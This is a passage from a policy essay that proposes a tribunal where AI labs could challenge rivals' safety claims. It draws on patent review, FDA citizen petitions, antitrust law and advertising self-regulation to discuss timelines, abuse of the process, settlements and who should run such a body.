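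**Release pauses automatically.** GAO's rule removes the respondent's reason to stall, but it lets a challenger keep a rival's product off the market just by filing a challenge. A 100-day pause would last almost as long as two Opus versions, and the challenger could sell its own model to the respondent's customers during it. If an AI tribunal upheld 14% of the challenges it decided, as GAO does, six out of seven pauses that lasted until a ruling would have delayed a model the tribunal then cleared.

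A partial release does less damage. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only in a limited preview while it waited for US government approval, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI described this as a short-term step that it did not expect to become standard.

**The tribunal may order a temporary limit on the model.** The challenger would have to show that serious harm is likely to occur before a full ruling, and the neutral tester would have to reproduce the challenger's result. This is the best general rule, because neither side benefits merely from filing or stalling. Its weakness is that judges must decide quickly with little evidence.

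The formula for the standard of proof, p > R / (R + C), also works for temporary orders if R counts only the loss from restricting a safe model until the ruling, and C only the harm from leaving an unsafe one unrestricted until then. Suppose an unsafe model would do $900 million of harm, spread evenly over a year, and restricting a safe one for eight weeks would cost $20 million. If the respondent runs the model on its own computers, the tribunal can still stop it after the ruling, so an unsafe model would do about $138 million of harm during an eight-week wait. The threshold for a temporary order is then 20/(20 + 138), or 13%. If the respondent is about to publish the weights, waiting risks the whole $900 million, and the threshold falls to 2%.

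Open weights therefore justify one exception. If a challenge with repeatable results arrives before a lab publishes a model's weights, publication should pause automatically until the tribunal decides whether to order a temporary limit. The pause should end after five days even if the tribunal has not decided.

For other models, the order should restrict as little as possible. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about a risky subject, an older model answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*. A tribunal could order a respondent to send all requests about the disputed subject to an older model, and customers could still use the new model for everything else. Rerouting would not help if the jailbreak also hides the request's subject from the filter. The tribunal might then have to limit the model to vetted customers or suspend it.

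### A calendar for Lab A and Lab B

Lab A says that Lab B's safeguard fails more than the promised 2% of the time, and it asks for a temporary limit because the harm is serious. The first five days of this proposed calendar are the emergency track. A challenger that does not ask for a temporary limit would go straight to the full track, which takes eight weeks from filing.

| Day | Step | What the speed sacrifices |
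|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lab A files its evidence, and the tribunal orders Lab B to preserve the model and its logs | Lab A cannot file first and build its case later |
| 1 | Lab B hands over a copy of the model, then receives Lab A's file | Lab B must hand over the model before it can study the accusation |
| 2–3 | The neutral tester repeats the eight failures and a sample of the other prompts, and an expert reads the answers | The tester cannot yet estimate the overall failure rate |
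| 4 | Lab B replies in a few pages | Lab B has little time for tests of its own |
| 5 | Three judges hear both labs and decide on a temporary limit | Some temporary orders will turn out to be wrong |
| 14 | The screening panel decides whether to open a full hearing | The labs cannot argue at length about whether the case deserves one |
| 21 | The tester settles its method after hearing objections, and Lab B hands over the relevant internal records | Lab A cannot search widely through Lab B's files |
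| 35 | The tester finishes 1,000 new prompts, and graders score the answers | The test will often miss a failure rate only slightly above 2% |
| 42 | Both labs comment on the draft report and file their final evidence | Experts get no second round of replies |
| 49 | The judges hold a one-day hearing | The judges hear only the most important witnesses |
| 56 | The tribunal rules | Fuller reasons may have to follow later |

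A ruling within eight weeks would often arrive before the disputed model had a successor, since the average gap between Opus models in 2026 is about that long. The tribunal could allow one extension of two weeks. Claims about a lab's internal safeguards would need longer, since Transluce alone spent six weeks on site at OpenAI. GAO's 100 days would be a sensible limit for those claims.

If the tribunal misses its deadline, the temporary limit should lapse unless Lab B caused the delay. Otherwise Lab A could benefit from dragging out the case. The emergency track also needs judges and testers on call, including at weekends. Even then, it could prevent a dangerous launch only if the challenger found the problem early. If rivals had the one or two weeks of access that Musk suggested, they would have to file several days before that period ended.

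### New versions, patches and withdrawn models

If a ruling bound only the exact version the tribunal tested, Lab B could escape it by changing the version number. The patent owner Kroy did something similar when it sued over patent claims nearly identical to ones it had already lost. But a ruling that bound every future model would punish Lab B for a weakness it may have fixed by then.

An order should apply to any product that still has the weakness the tribunal found. A finding that an underlying model has a dangerous ability should cover every product built on that model, but a finding that a filter is weak should cover only the products that use the filter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards and is available only to approved customers. A ruling on the model's ability to attack computer systems would cover both, while a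 ruling on Fable 5's filter would have little bearing on Mythos 5.

When Lab B has a new version ready, the tester should check it with the prompts it kept back. If the new version passes, Lab B can release it without the restriction. If it fails, the order applies to it too, and nobody needs to file a new challenge. These checks should stop once two versions in a row have passed. A ruling in Lab B's favour should cover only the version tested, because a later one could be worse.

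The temporary limit should end as soon as a patch passes the same check. Anthropic's new filter blocked over 99% of tested attempts to use the technique that Amazon had found, according to American Companies' *Trump administration lifts export controls on Anthropic Claude*, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. The tester should also try harmless requests, since a filter can meet any failure limit by blocking nearly everything. After Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it performed worse (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

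It is harder to decide whether a patch should end the whole case. If it always did, a lab could release a model carelessly, let its rivals find the flaws and fix only those. But a lab would have less reason to fix anything before the ruling if a patch could never end the case. If Lab B admits the weakness and repairs it before day 14, when the full hearing would open, the tribunal could close the case and publish a short account of what went wrong. This would encourage the kind of early correction that government agencies often make. After day 14, a successful patch would lift any restriction, but the tribunal would still rule on whether Lab B had broken its promise.

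The tribunal can usually drop a case if the respondent withdraws the model and no other product shares the weakness. But withdrawal may not be permanent. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of the models it has publicly released and hopes to make old ones available again. The tribunal should therefore keep the tester's results and copy of the model, and reopen the case if the respondent brings the model back.

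## How could rivals misuse the process, or fail to use it?

When Congress created inter partes review, a House committee warned companies not to use the new procedures as "tools for harassment", a line that C4IP quotes in its case for tighter limits. Labs could also use an AI tribunal to harass rivals, or they could fail to file a challenge even when they know that a rival's model is dangerous.

### How common are repeat petitions?

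According to USPTO's *Multiple Petitions Study* (2025), 54% of the petitions for inter partes review that companies filed up to September 2024 challenged a patent that faced several petitions, and 35% followed an earlier petition. C4IP, which favours patent owners, cites both figures as proof that duplication is normal.

Both figures count unrelated companies together. The law firm Sterne Kessler points out that the 54% also includes the first petition against each patent, which is not a repeat. A lawyer at Bracewell (2025) noticed that the study counts petitions rather than patents, a change from earlier years. For example, if seven patents each face one petition and three patents each face three, nine of the 16 petitions (56%) are "one of multiple", although 70% of the patents faced only one.

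Two earlier studies distinguish between kinds of repeat petitions. *An Analysis of Multiple Petitions in AIA Trials* (2017), by senior PTAB judges Ruschke and Saindon, examined 7,168 petitions against 4,376 patents. An earlier edition of the USPTO's *Multiple Petitions Study* tracked companies that challenged the same patent more than once.

| What the study counted | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
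| Petitions among several against one patent, from any company | 54% | September 2012 to September 2024 |
| Petitions that followed an earlier one, from any company | 35% | September 2012 to September 2024 |
| Challenged patents that faced more than one petition | 33% | To June 2017 |
| Challenged patents that faced more than one petitioner | 15% | To June 2017 |
| Petitions that a company filed after a decision on its own earlier petition | 5% | To June 2017 |
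| Challenges in which the same company filed again more than 90 days later | 1.7% | Fiscal 2022 |

**Repeat challenges by the same company**, the kind that most resembles harassment, are now rare. The office counted 99 in fiscal 2015 and 17 in fiscal 2022, and it opened trials in only three of the 17.

When **several defendants each file a petition**, it is usually because the patent owner sued them. In the largest group that Ruschke and Saindon found, companies filed 125 petitions against 10 related patents. All the petitioners were defendants, and the court would not pause its case unless they petitioned. More than half of the petitions were effectively copies, filed to join an existing case. No claim faced more than one ground of attack, and the PTAB found every claim unpatentable.

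Companies file **parallel petitions** (petitions from one company within 90 days of each other) partly because of the word limit. Arnold & Porter (2018) argues that a petitioner with several good arguments often cannot fit them into one petition. But in 2019 the PTAB began requiring petitioners to rank their parallel petitions and explain why they needed more than one. The share of challenges with parallel petitions then fell from 20% to 7% in three years, so companies evidently did not need many of them. An AI tribunal could avoid the problem by limiting the length of the argument but not of the test records.

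Repeated challenges are expensive for the patent owner even when they are justified. C4IP cites a 2023 survey in which the median cost of an electrical or computer case was $350,000 through the hearing, so three cases would cost about $1 million.

### Trying again after losing

General Plastic filed a set of petitions challenging Canon's patents and lost at the screening stage because its arguments were too weak. It then filed a second set, which the PTAB also refused. In 2017 the PTAB made its reasoning binding on later panels. A company that has read the patent owner's reply and the judges' decision can use them to repair its petition, while the owner has to pay for another defence.

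Under *General Plastic*, the judges consider:

1. Whether the same petitioner has already challenged the same claims.
2. Whether it knew, or should have known, of the new documents when it first filed.
3. Whether it had already seen the owner's reply or the PTAB's decision.
4. How long it waited after finding the new documents.
5. Whether it has a good explanation for the delay.
6. The PTAB's limited resources.
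7. The one-year deadline for finishing a trial.

Repeat attempts by the same company fell from 86 in fiscal 2017 to 22 in fiscal 2019. The October 2025 study found that, across all companies, the share of petitions that were "one of multiple" fell from 61% before the ruling to 50% after it. The true drop may be smaller, because someone could still challenge the newer patents again.

The factors work less well against companies that take turns. If three kettle makers challenge the same patent one after another, each can truthfully say that it has never challenged the patent before.

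### Two attempts to profit from petitions

Kyle Bass, a hedge fund manager, set up the Coalition for Affordable Drugs in 2015. Its stated goal, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *USPTO Permits Hedge Fund Patent Challenges*, was to attack patents that "have little value other than to drive up prescription drug prices". The drug company Celgene, which faced five of the petitions, accused Bass of short selling its stock. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Bass could profit if a petition frightened Celgene's investors, whether or not it succeeded.

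The PTAB refused to punish Bass in September 2015 (Queler and Shankar, 2015, *Bass Escapes Sanctions in Celgene IPR*). It reasoned that profit is "at the heart of nearly every patent" and of nearly every review too, as Foley & Lardner reports. The petitions had some substance, since the PTAB opened trials on seven of the first 14 it decided, including four of the five against Celgene (Managing IP, *Celgene win leaves Bass even in PTAB institution game*). The PTAB opened trials on 68% of petitions overall that year, but 14 petitions are too few for a firm comparison.

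OpenSky Industries used a patent challenge to seek payment from the companies involved. VLSI Technology had won a $2.2 billion verdict against Intel for infringing two chip patents, and months later OpenSky challenged one of the patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *VLSI Patent Challenger's $413,000 Sanction Scrutinized on Appeal* (2026). OpenSky then negotiated with both sides. Kathi Vidal, the patent office's director at the time, found that it had offered to undermine its own case if VLSI paid it.

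OpenSky's petition was nevertheless strong. Vidal put Intel, which had joined the case, in charge of the challenge. IPWatchdog's *Vidal Awards VLSI Attorney Fees for OpenSky Abuse* (2024) recounts that in December 2022 she agreed with the PTAB that the challenge had compelling merit. She removed OpenSky from the case so that it could not benefit, then brought OpenSky back two months later and ordered it to pay VLSI's legal fees. USPTO (2023) set the amount at $413,264.15.

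OpenSky has fought the order, arguing that it always intended to put any deal into a written settlement and that the law does not explicitly let the Director award fees (IPWatchdog, *OpenSky Brief Raises Several APA, Constitutional Challenges to Vidal's Sanctions Order*, 2025). In May 2026, appeal judges wondered whether they could review the sanctions (Kass, *Fed. Circ. Doubts Ability To Review Sanctions From VLSI Saga*, 2026). At a hearing the next month, OpenSky's lawyer called the award arbitrary (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026).

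An AI tribunal should follow Vidal's decision to punish the challenger but let the case continue. Dismissing a sound challenge because Lab A behaved badly would harm Lab B's customers and the public.

### What the other curbs miss

The time bar applies only to companies that the patent owner has sued, and OpenSky was not one of them. It also does not apply to a company that asks to join someone else's case, so Intel could take part after its own one-year deadline had passed.

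Estoppel does not stop a petitioner from filing several petitions before the first final written decision, and a petitioner can avoid it by settling. It would not have stopped Bass from profiting, because a share price can fall on the day a petition is filed.

In October 2025, according to Fish & Richardson, the patent office went back to requiring petitioners to submit a complete list of the **real parties in interest** before it opens a trial, with no chance to correct the list after filing. A patent owner who thinks the office has accepted an incomplete list may be unable to appeal. IP Update reports that in April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that it cannot review such objections if they are closely tied to the decision to open a trial. Disclosure also does little to stop a petitioner like Bass, whose involvement was public knowledge.

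Fees and sanctions are small compared with the stakes. OpenSky's penalty was about 0.02% of the verdict against Intel. Suppose a lab gains $50 million by delaying a rival, and the tribunal catches one abuse in four. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make the abuse unprofitable, and the threat of a penalty that large would also deter honest challengers. It is better to remove the gain from delay.

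The PREVAIL Act would keep hedge funds out of patent challenges by limiting petitions mainly to nonprofits and companies at risk of an infringement suit. Its supporters complain of petitions that "depress stock prices and extort settlements". A similar limit at an AI tribunal would not stop a financier from paying a small AI developer to file.

### How drug companies used safety petitions to delay rivals

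Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refuse an action. The maker of a brand-name drug can use one to argue that a cheaper generic copy needs more testing. The FDA often held back approval of the generic until it had answered the petition, so even a bad petition could delay a competitor. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day, far more than most petitions cost to write.

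ViroPharma, which sold the antibiotic Vancocin, petitioned the FDA in March 2006. In April 2012 the agency rejected the petition and approved generic versions the same day. The Federal Trade Commission later sued, alleging that ViroPharma had made 43 filings with the FDA to delay competition. The commission lost in 2019 because an appeals court held that the law it sued under did not cover conduct that had ended years earlier.

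Congress changed the rules in 2007. The FDA may no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless it finds the delay necessary to protect public health. It must answer the petition within 150 days, down from the original 180. Petitioners must certify when they learned the information they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA can quickly reject a petition whose main purpose is delay, but only if the petition raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

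Companies kept filing petitions, and the FDA denied 92% of those it decided under these rules from 2011 to 2015, according to the law professor Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti. A high denial rate does not prove bad faith, since a company can sincerely worry about a generic and be wrong. But companies filed many of the petitions shortly before the brand-name drug lost its protection from competition, which suggests that the purpose was often delay.

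An AI safety challenge is more like these petitions than like a patent review, because a competitor cites public safety to keep a product off the market. The 2007 law supports the rule that filing a challenge should not by itself stop a release. It also shows a weakness in the proposed exception for open weights, under which a challenge with repeatable results pauses publication for up to five days. Four labs filing one after another could delay publication by 20 days. The tribunal should therefore allow only one automatic pause per release. Later challengers would have to persuade the judges to order a temporary limit.

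### Rules against misuse

A lab that loses a challenge should be able to challenge the same version of the model again only if it has new evidence. Suppose Lab A has failed to prove that Lab B's safeguard exceeds its 2% limit. The table shows how the rule would apply to four possible second challenges.

| Lab A's second challenge | Full hearing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 200 more prompts of the same kind | No | Lab A could have run them the first time |
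| A jailbreak that a researcher published after the ruling | Yes | Lab A could not have used it before |
| The original prompts, which now succeed against a changed filter | Yes | The ruling covered only the old version |
| A stronger jailbreak that Lab A had held back | Only if the alleged harm is grave | Lab A should pay for the wasted hearing, but the public should not have to live with the danger |

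The last row departs from patent law, where estoppel can bar a petitioner from later using evidence it held back, such as an old catalogue. Patent law can do this because other companies can still use the catalogue to challenge the patent. Only a few labs can challenge a model, so if one of them holds back a jailbreak, it's possible that nobody else has found it.

New test results should not replace old ones. Suppose the neutral tester's first test found 20 failures in 1,000 prompts, exactly at the 2% limit, and a second test of the same version finds 29. A safeguard that just meets the limit would do that badly in only about 3% of tests, so the second result looks like a breach. But the two tests together give 49 failures in 2,000 prompts, and the same safeguard would do that badly about 9% of the time. The tribunal should combine all comparable results, or a lab could keep testing until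 one result looked like a breach by chance.

Other labs should be free to bring their own challenges, even if Lab A has lost. But each lab should have to explain what its challenge adds to the earlier record, so that labs can't take turns bringing the same evidence. Labs with the same complaint should join Lab A's case before the full hearing opens, as defendants do when they copy and join each other's patent petitions.

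The tribunal should also copy the FDA's certification by requiring Lab A to state when it first obtained its result, who paid for the work and who stands to gain. This would expose a lab that found a danger in May but saved it for Lab B's launch in September. A fixed deadline for challenges after a model's release would be a mistake, since it would exclude dangers discovered later.

Investments complicate the list of interested parties. If Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, challenged an OpenAI model and lost, Anthropic should be able to bring its own case unless it had paid for Amazon's challenge or helped control it. Amazon should still have to disclose the investment.

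Finally, a challenger, its staff and its funders should not trade in the respondent's shares from the time they start preparing a case until the ruling is public. This rule would have removed the profit that Celgene accused Bass of seeking. A challenger would still benefit when its rival lost customers, but the tribunal could not remove that benefit without removing one of the main reasons to file.

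### Why might no lab file?

Most patent petitioners are already fighting a lawsuit over the patent, so they have a reason to pay for a challenge to it. Even so, Ruschke and Saindon found that fewer than a fifth of patent lawsuits involved a patent under review. A lab that finds a danger in a rival's model usually faces no lawsuit over it and loses nothing right away by doing nothing.

Most of the benefit of a challenge would go to people outside the lab that brought it. Suppose a challenge to Lab B's model would cost Lab A $6 million and have a 60% chance of success. A win would save the public $200 million of expected harm. It would also save each of Lab B's four competitors, including Lab A, $5 million, because a disaster would bring lawsuits and tighter rules for the whole industry. Lab A would spend $6 million for an expected gain of $3 million. The four competitors together would have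 an expected gain of $12 million, but each would prefer that another lab paid.

Lab A might also win some of Lab B's customers, which could make the case worth bringing. But that motive is strongest when Lab B's model is popular, whether or not it is dangerous, so a little-used model with a serious flaw might not be challenged at all.

Labs may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation. If Lab A files a challenge, Lab B can examine Lab A's models and file its own. Suppose Lab A would gain $10 million from its challenge and lose $30 million from Lab B's. Lab A is then better off staying silent, and so is Lab B if its position is similar. They don't need to propose a deal, because each can see that the other hasn't filed. Silence is easier to maintain among five labs than among hundreds of companies, though a newcomer with little to lose could break it.

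Until a tribunal exists, nobody can measure how often labs would fail to challenge their rivals, and recent events give mixed evidence. Amazon reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5 to the US government despite its investment in Anthropic, but warning officials is much easier than fighting a public case. OpenAI and Anthropic published problems they found in each other's models in 2025, but both had agreed to the tests.

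The tribunal should allow labs to retaliate with counter-challenges. If Lab A challenges Lab B's model, and Lab B responds by proving that Lab A's model is dangerous too, the public benefits from both challenges. Counter-challenges should face the same screen as any other case, and neither case should wait for the other.

### Settlements that bury a danger

Lab A and Lab B could also make a deal after Lab A files a challenge. Lab B might offer cheap computing power or a licence in return for Lab A withdrawing the challenge. Both labs would be better off, but customers would keep using a model that Lab A believed to be unsafe.

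Drug companies have made comparable deals, in which a brand-name company paid a generic competitor to drop its challenge to a patent and stay off the market for a few years. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such payments can break antitrust law, partly because a large, unexplained payment suggests that the company doubted its patent would survive. Similarly, if Lab B pays $80 million to end a case that would cost $6 million to fight, it probably expects to lose something much more valuable if the case continues.

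The parties to a patent review can ask the patent office to keep their settlement out of the public file. An AI tribunal should see any settlement between labs in full, including side payments and promises about future challenges, and publish the main terms. It should refuse to recognise any promise not to bring a later safety challenge.

A settlement should end the case only if the complaint concerned a minor broken promise or the neutral tester confirms that Lab B has fixed the problem. Otherwise, another lab could take over the case, as Intel did from OpenSky, or the tribunal could appoint an independent lawyer to present the evidence Lab A has already filed. Lab A would have to keep its experts available for questioning.

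When the danger is serious, the rule that a settlement cannot end the case is meant to give Lab B less reason to settle. Some may object to this, but Lab B could still make an early repair, and the labs can agree at any time on who pays the legal costs.

### Antitrust law on silence and sham challenges

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Labs that separately decide not to challenge each other have made no agreement, so the ban probably does not apply to them. Two labs that promised not to challenge each other would be taking a much greater legal risk.

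Antitrust law can also discourage useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter labs from working together, even if that fear has little legal basis. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead's examples of cooperation range from testing each other's models to jointly pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause looks especially risky under antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

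The law gives more protection to companies that ask the government to act against a rival. Under the Supreme Court's *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, such a request is generally immune from antitrust claims, even if the company wants to hurt a competitor. Sham requests are not protected. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the company is using the process itself, rather than the outcome, to harm its rival.

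A strong case therefore keeps its protection even when a company brings it for a bad reason. *Fed. Circ. Debates Line Between Extortion And Settlement* (Kass, 2026) reports that OpenSky relies on this argument and that appeal judges asked in June 2026 whether the doctrine covers its conduct. An AI tribunal should write its own rules on misconduct instead of borrowing the sham test, which would catch only the most hopeless challenges.

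If labs set up the tribunal by contract, challengers might not have *Noerr-Pennington* immunity. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private association's safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and they won narrowly. The Supreme Court held that the immunity did not protect them, even though many local governments adopted the code as law.

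That precedent would discourage labs from rigging a private tribunal, but an honest lab might also hesitate to file if losing could expose it to an antitrust suit for triple damages. Congress could protect any challenger that files its full test record and certifies its interests truthfully. The exemption that Banks and Schiff proposed covers information sharing, so it might not protect a lab that asks a private tribunal to restrict a rival's product.

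### Giving labs a reason to speak up

The simplest incentive is to make the respondent pay a successful challenger's costs. In the earlier example, Lab A would then pay its own $6 million in costs only if it lost. The chance of that is 40%, so its expected cost would fall to $2.4 million, less than its expected gain of $3 million. Losing challengers should normally pay only their own costs, because making them pay the respondent's as well would discourage uncertain but important cases.

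Recovering costs does not help a lab that fears retaliation. Labs should therefore have a duty to report serious dangers to the tribunal in confidence, whether or not they want to bring a challenge. The independent lawyer who takes over abandoned cases could also investigate these reports and bring a challenge. The respondent might guess who made the report, since few labs could have done the tests, but it would be harder to retaliate against a lab that had only done its duty.

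The duty to report could make matters worse if labs responded by testing less to avoid finding anything they would have to report. Labs with early access to a rival's model should therefore have to run an agreed minimum set of tests and keep the results. If a disaster followed, the tribunal could check whether any lab had seen a warning sign and failed to report it.

The tribunal also needs a way to tell whether labs are staying silent about problems in rivals' models. A year without challenges could mean that every model was safe or that no lab wanted to start a dispute. The neutral tester could examine a few randomly chosen models each year that no lab had challenged. If it easily found serious problems that competitors had the access and skill to find, the tribunal would have good reason to suspect that labs were holding back, and the independent lawyer could bring the cases they had not.

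## Who should decide, what could they order, and who could overturn it?

In December 2026 Lab A could report Lab B's leaky safeguard to officials in California, Brussels or Washington, but none of them would have to hold a hearing.

### Where a lab can complain today

California law already prohibits some of what Lab A alleges. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that build the most advanced models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models.

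But only the state's attorney general, not Lab A, can sue under SB 53. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the act gives no one the power to order a repair or take a model off the market. Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the term mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, so eight bad answers in a rival's test would not count.

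SB 53 is mainly meant to produce evidence for later policies, as Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*. Companies design their own risk management and disclose it, and the state can check what they say. New York and Illinois have similar laws, but a lawsuit by SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI, could threaten all three. The company argues that another California law, which requires summaries of training data, unconstitutionally forces it to speak. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for SpaceXAI could undermine nearly any disclosure law, although a lawyer who opposes the suit expects California to win.

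**The European Union** has much stronger powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026. "Downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on a model, may complain that a model developer has broken the act. The definition includes companies that build on their own models, so a literal reading would let Lab A complain about Lab B without being its customer, although the drafters seem to have had customers in mind. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

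The Commission can then demand documents, have the model tested, and ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $30 billion in revenue, 3% is $900 million. The act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones. But it sets no deadline for answering a complaint, and Lab A would be an informant rather than a party to the case, with no right to question Lab B's evidence.

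The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no power to order anything. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British body, the AI Security Institute, does not want to impose requirements on developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

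The US government can act forcefully, as it did when an export order took Fable 5 offline, but no regular procedure led to that order. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "morally binding" White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The controls are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), and by early November the administration had not said how it would check them.

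### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could eventually house a tribunal. The plan grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding so that the organisation could afford first-rate researchers and enough computing power.

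Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the idea. 李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

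As planned in September, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary safety promises
- accredit independent auditors.

The third function on the list would help a tribunal a good deal, because judges could refer to a shared reading of phrases such as "significantly help". The list does not include deciding disputes. The founders had not settled whether the authority would test models itself, how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre, or what enforcement powers it would have.

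Membership is the most contentious question, because the authority would set the thresholds that determine which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. Three companies could therefore write the rules for when their competitors' models need testing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, more cynically, that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another organisation.

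By early December the authority did not appear to have started work.

The founders modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but FINRA's power depends on federal law, which requires most American brokers that deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. A broker that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision, because a private body should not use government power unsupervised. The planned authority would have no government supervisor, but it would also lack the legal power to keep labs as members, so a lab that disliked a ruling could leave.

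### How advertisers already judge each other's claims

The National Advertising Division (NAD) shows that a voluntary forum can work if the government stands behind it. American advertisers set it up in 1971 as part of a system of self-regulation, and a nonprofit, BBB National Programs, now runs it. Most of its cases are complaints by one company that a competitor's national advertising is misleading. A standard case goes like this:

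1. The challenger identifies the claims it disputes, files its evidence and pays a fee. NAD will not normally take a dispute that is already in court.
2. The advertiser has 15 business days to respond, and has to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claims.
3. The challenger replies, the advertiser answers, and each side can meet NAD's lawyers separately.
4. NAD publishes a decision recommending that the advertiser keep, change or drop each claim.
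5. The advertiser states whether it will comply. It can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, where a panel of five, including one member of the public, hears the case. A challenger that loses needs permission to appeal.
6. If the advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, NAD usually refers the matter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and announces the referral.

A standard NAD case takes several months, but a fast track for simple, single-issue disputes produces a decision in about 20 business days. The advertiser may show trade secrets to NAD and give the challenger only a summary.

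BBB National Programs, which runs the process, reports a compliance rate above 90%. But complying usually means rewriting an advertisement, which costs much less than withdrawing an AI model. A company that refuses also knows that deceptive advertising is illegal and that the FTC may choose to act.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) could hear challenges to a lab's advertised safety claims under its current rules, because these are ordinary advertising claims. In 2025 it recommended that Apple change or drop its claim that Apple Intelligence was "available now", because some of the AI features had not been released. But NAD's lawyers are not equipped to determine how often a model's safeguard against biological weapons fails.

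A private AI tribunal could use the same kind of referral. If Lab B ignored a ruling that it had broken its own framework, the tribunal could send the file to California's attorney general, who would receive a case the tribunal had already tested rather than a rival's accusation. The referral would be much weaker if Lab B's promise had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, or if the tribunal's order went beyond what Lab B had promised.

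NAD also forbids companies to use its decisions in their marketing. AT&T went to court in October 2025 after NAD objected to an advertising campaign that cited NAD decisions against T-Mobile. AI labs would also be tempted to advertise rulings against their rivals, so a tribunal's rules should let them link to a ruling but not advertise it.

### A law, an industry body or a contract?

The tribunal could be a government body, part of an industry organisation like the planned authority, or a panel of private arbitrators whose decisions the labs agree by contract to accept.

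| | Government tribunal | Industry body | Arbitration by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from labs | Strong, if judges hold no shares in them | Weak, if the largest labs pay for it and govern it | Good, if neither side picks the judges |
| Independence from politicians | Depends on who appoints and removes the judges | Good | Good |
| Expertise | Public salaries make it hard to hire from labs | Easy access to specialists, many with ties to labs | Can choose specialists for each case |
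| Labs that never agreed to it | Covered if they operate in the country | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign labs | Covered if they sell in the country | Covered if they join | Covered if they sign |
| If a lab disobeys | Court order, and penalties if the law allows them | Expulsion, publicity, referral to government | A court can enforce the ruling |

Only a government tribunal could deal with a lab that refuses to take part, which may well be the lab whose models most need examining. It would also face the most legal obstacles. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine someone for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. A government tribunal that fined labs for false safety statements might meet the same objection. Forcing a lab to correct a statement would invite the compelled-speech argument that SpaceXAI is making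 against California. A private tribunal avoids both problems because those constitutional rights limit what the government can do, not what companies can agree to by contract.

Arbitration has an advantage with foreign labs because courts in more than 170 countries, including China and the United States, enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention. They can refuse on limited grounds, such as public policy. A Chinese lab that would never accept an American agency might accept a neutral panel in Singapore, though getting it to sign an arbitration agreement would still be hard.

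A lab that loses a case would need a reason to stay in a private system. Each lab could deposit a large sum that it forfeits if it disobeys an order, and members could refuse early access to their models to any lab that leaves. The second sanction needs care, since a joint refusal to deal with a competitor can break antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs generally have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, and sees several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

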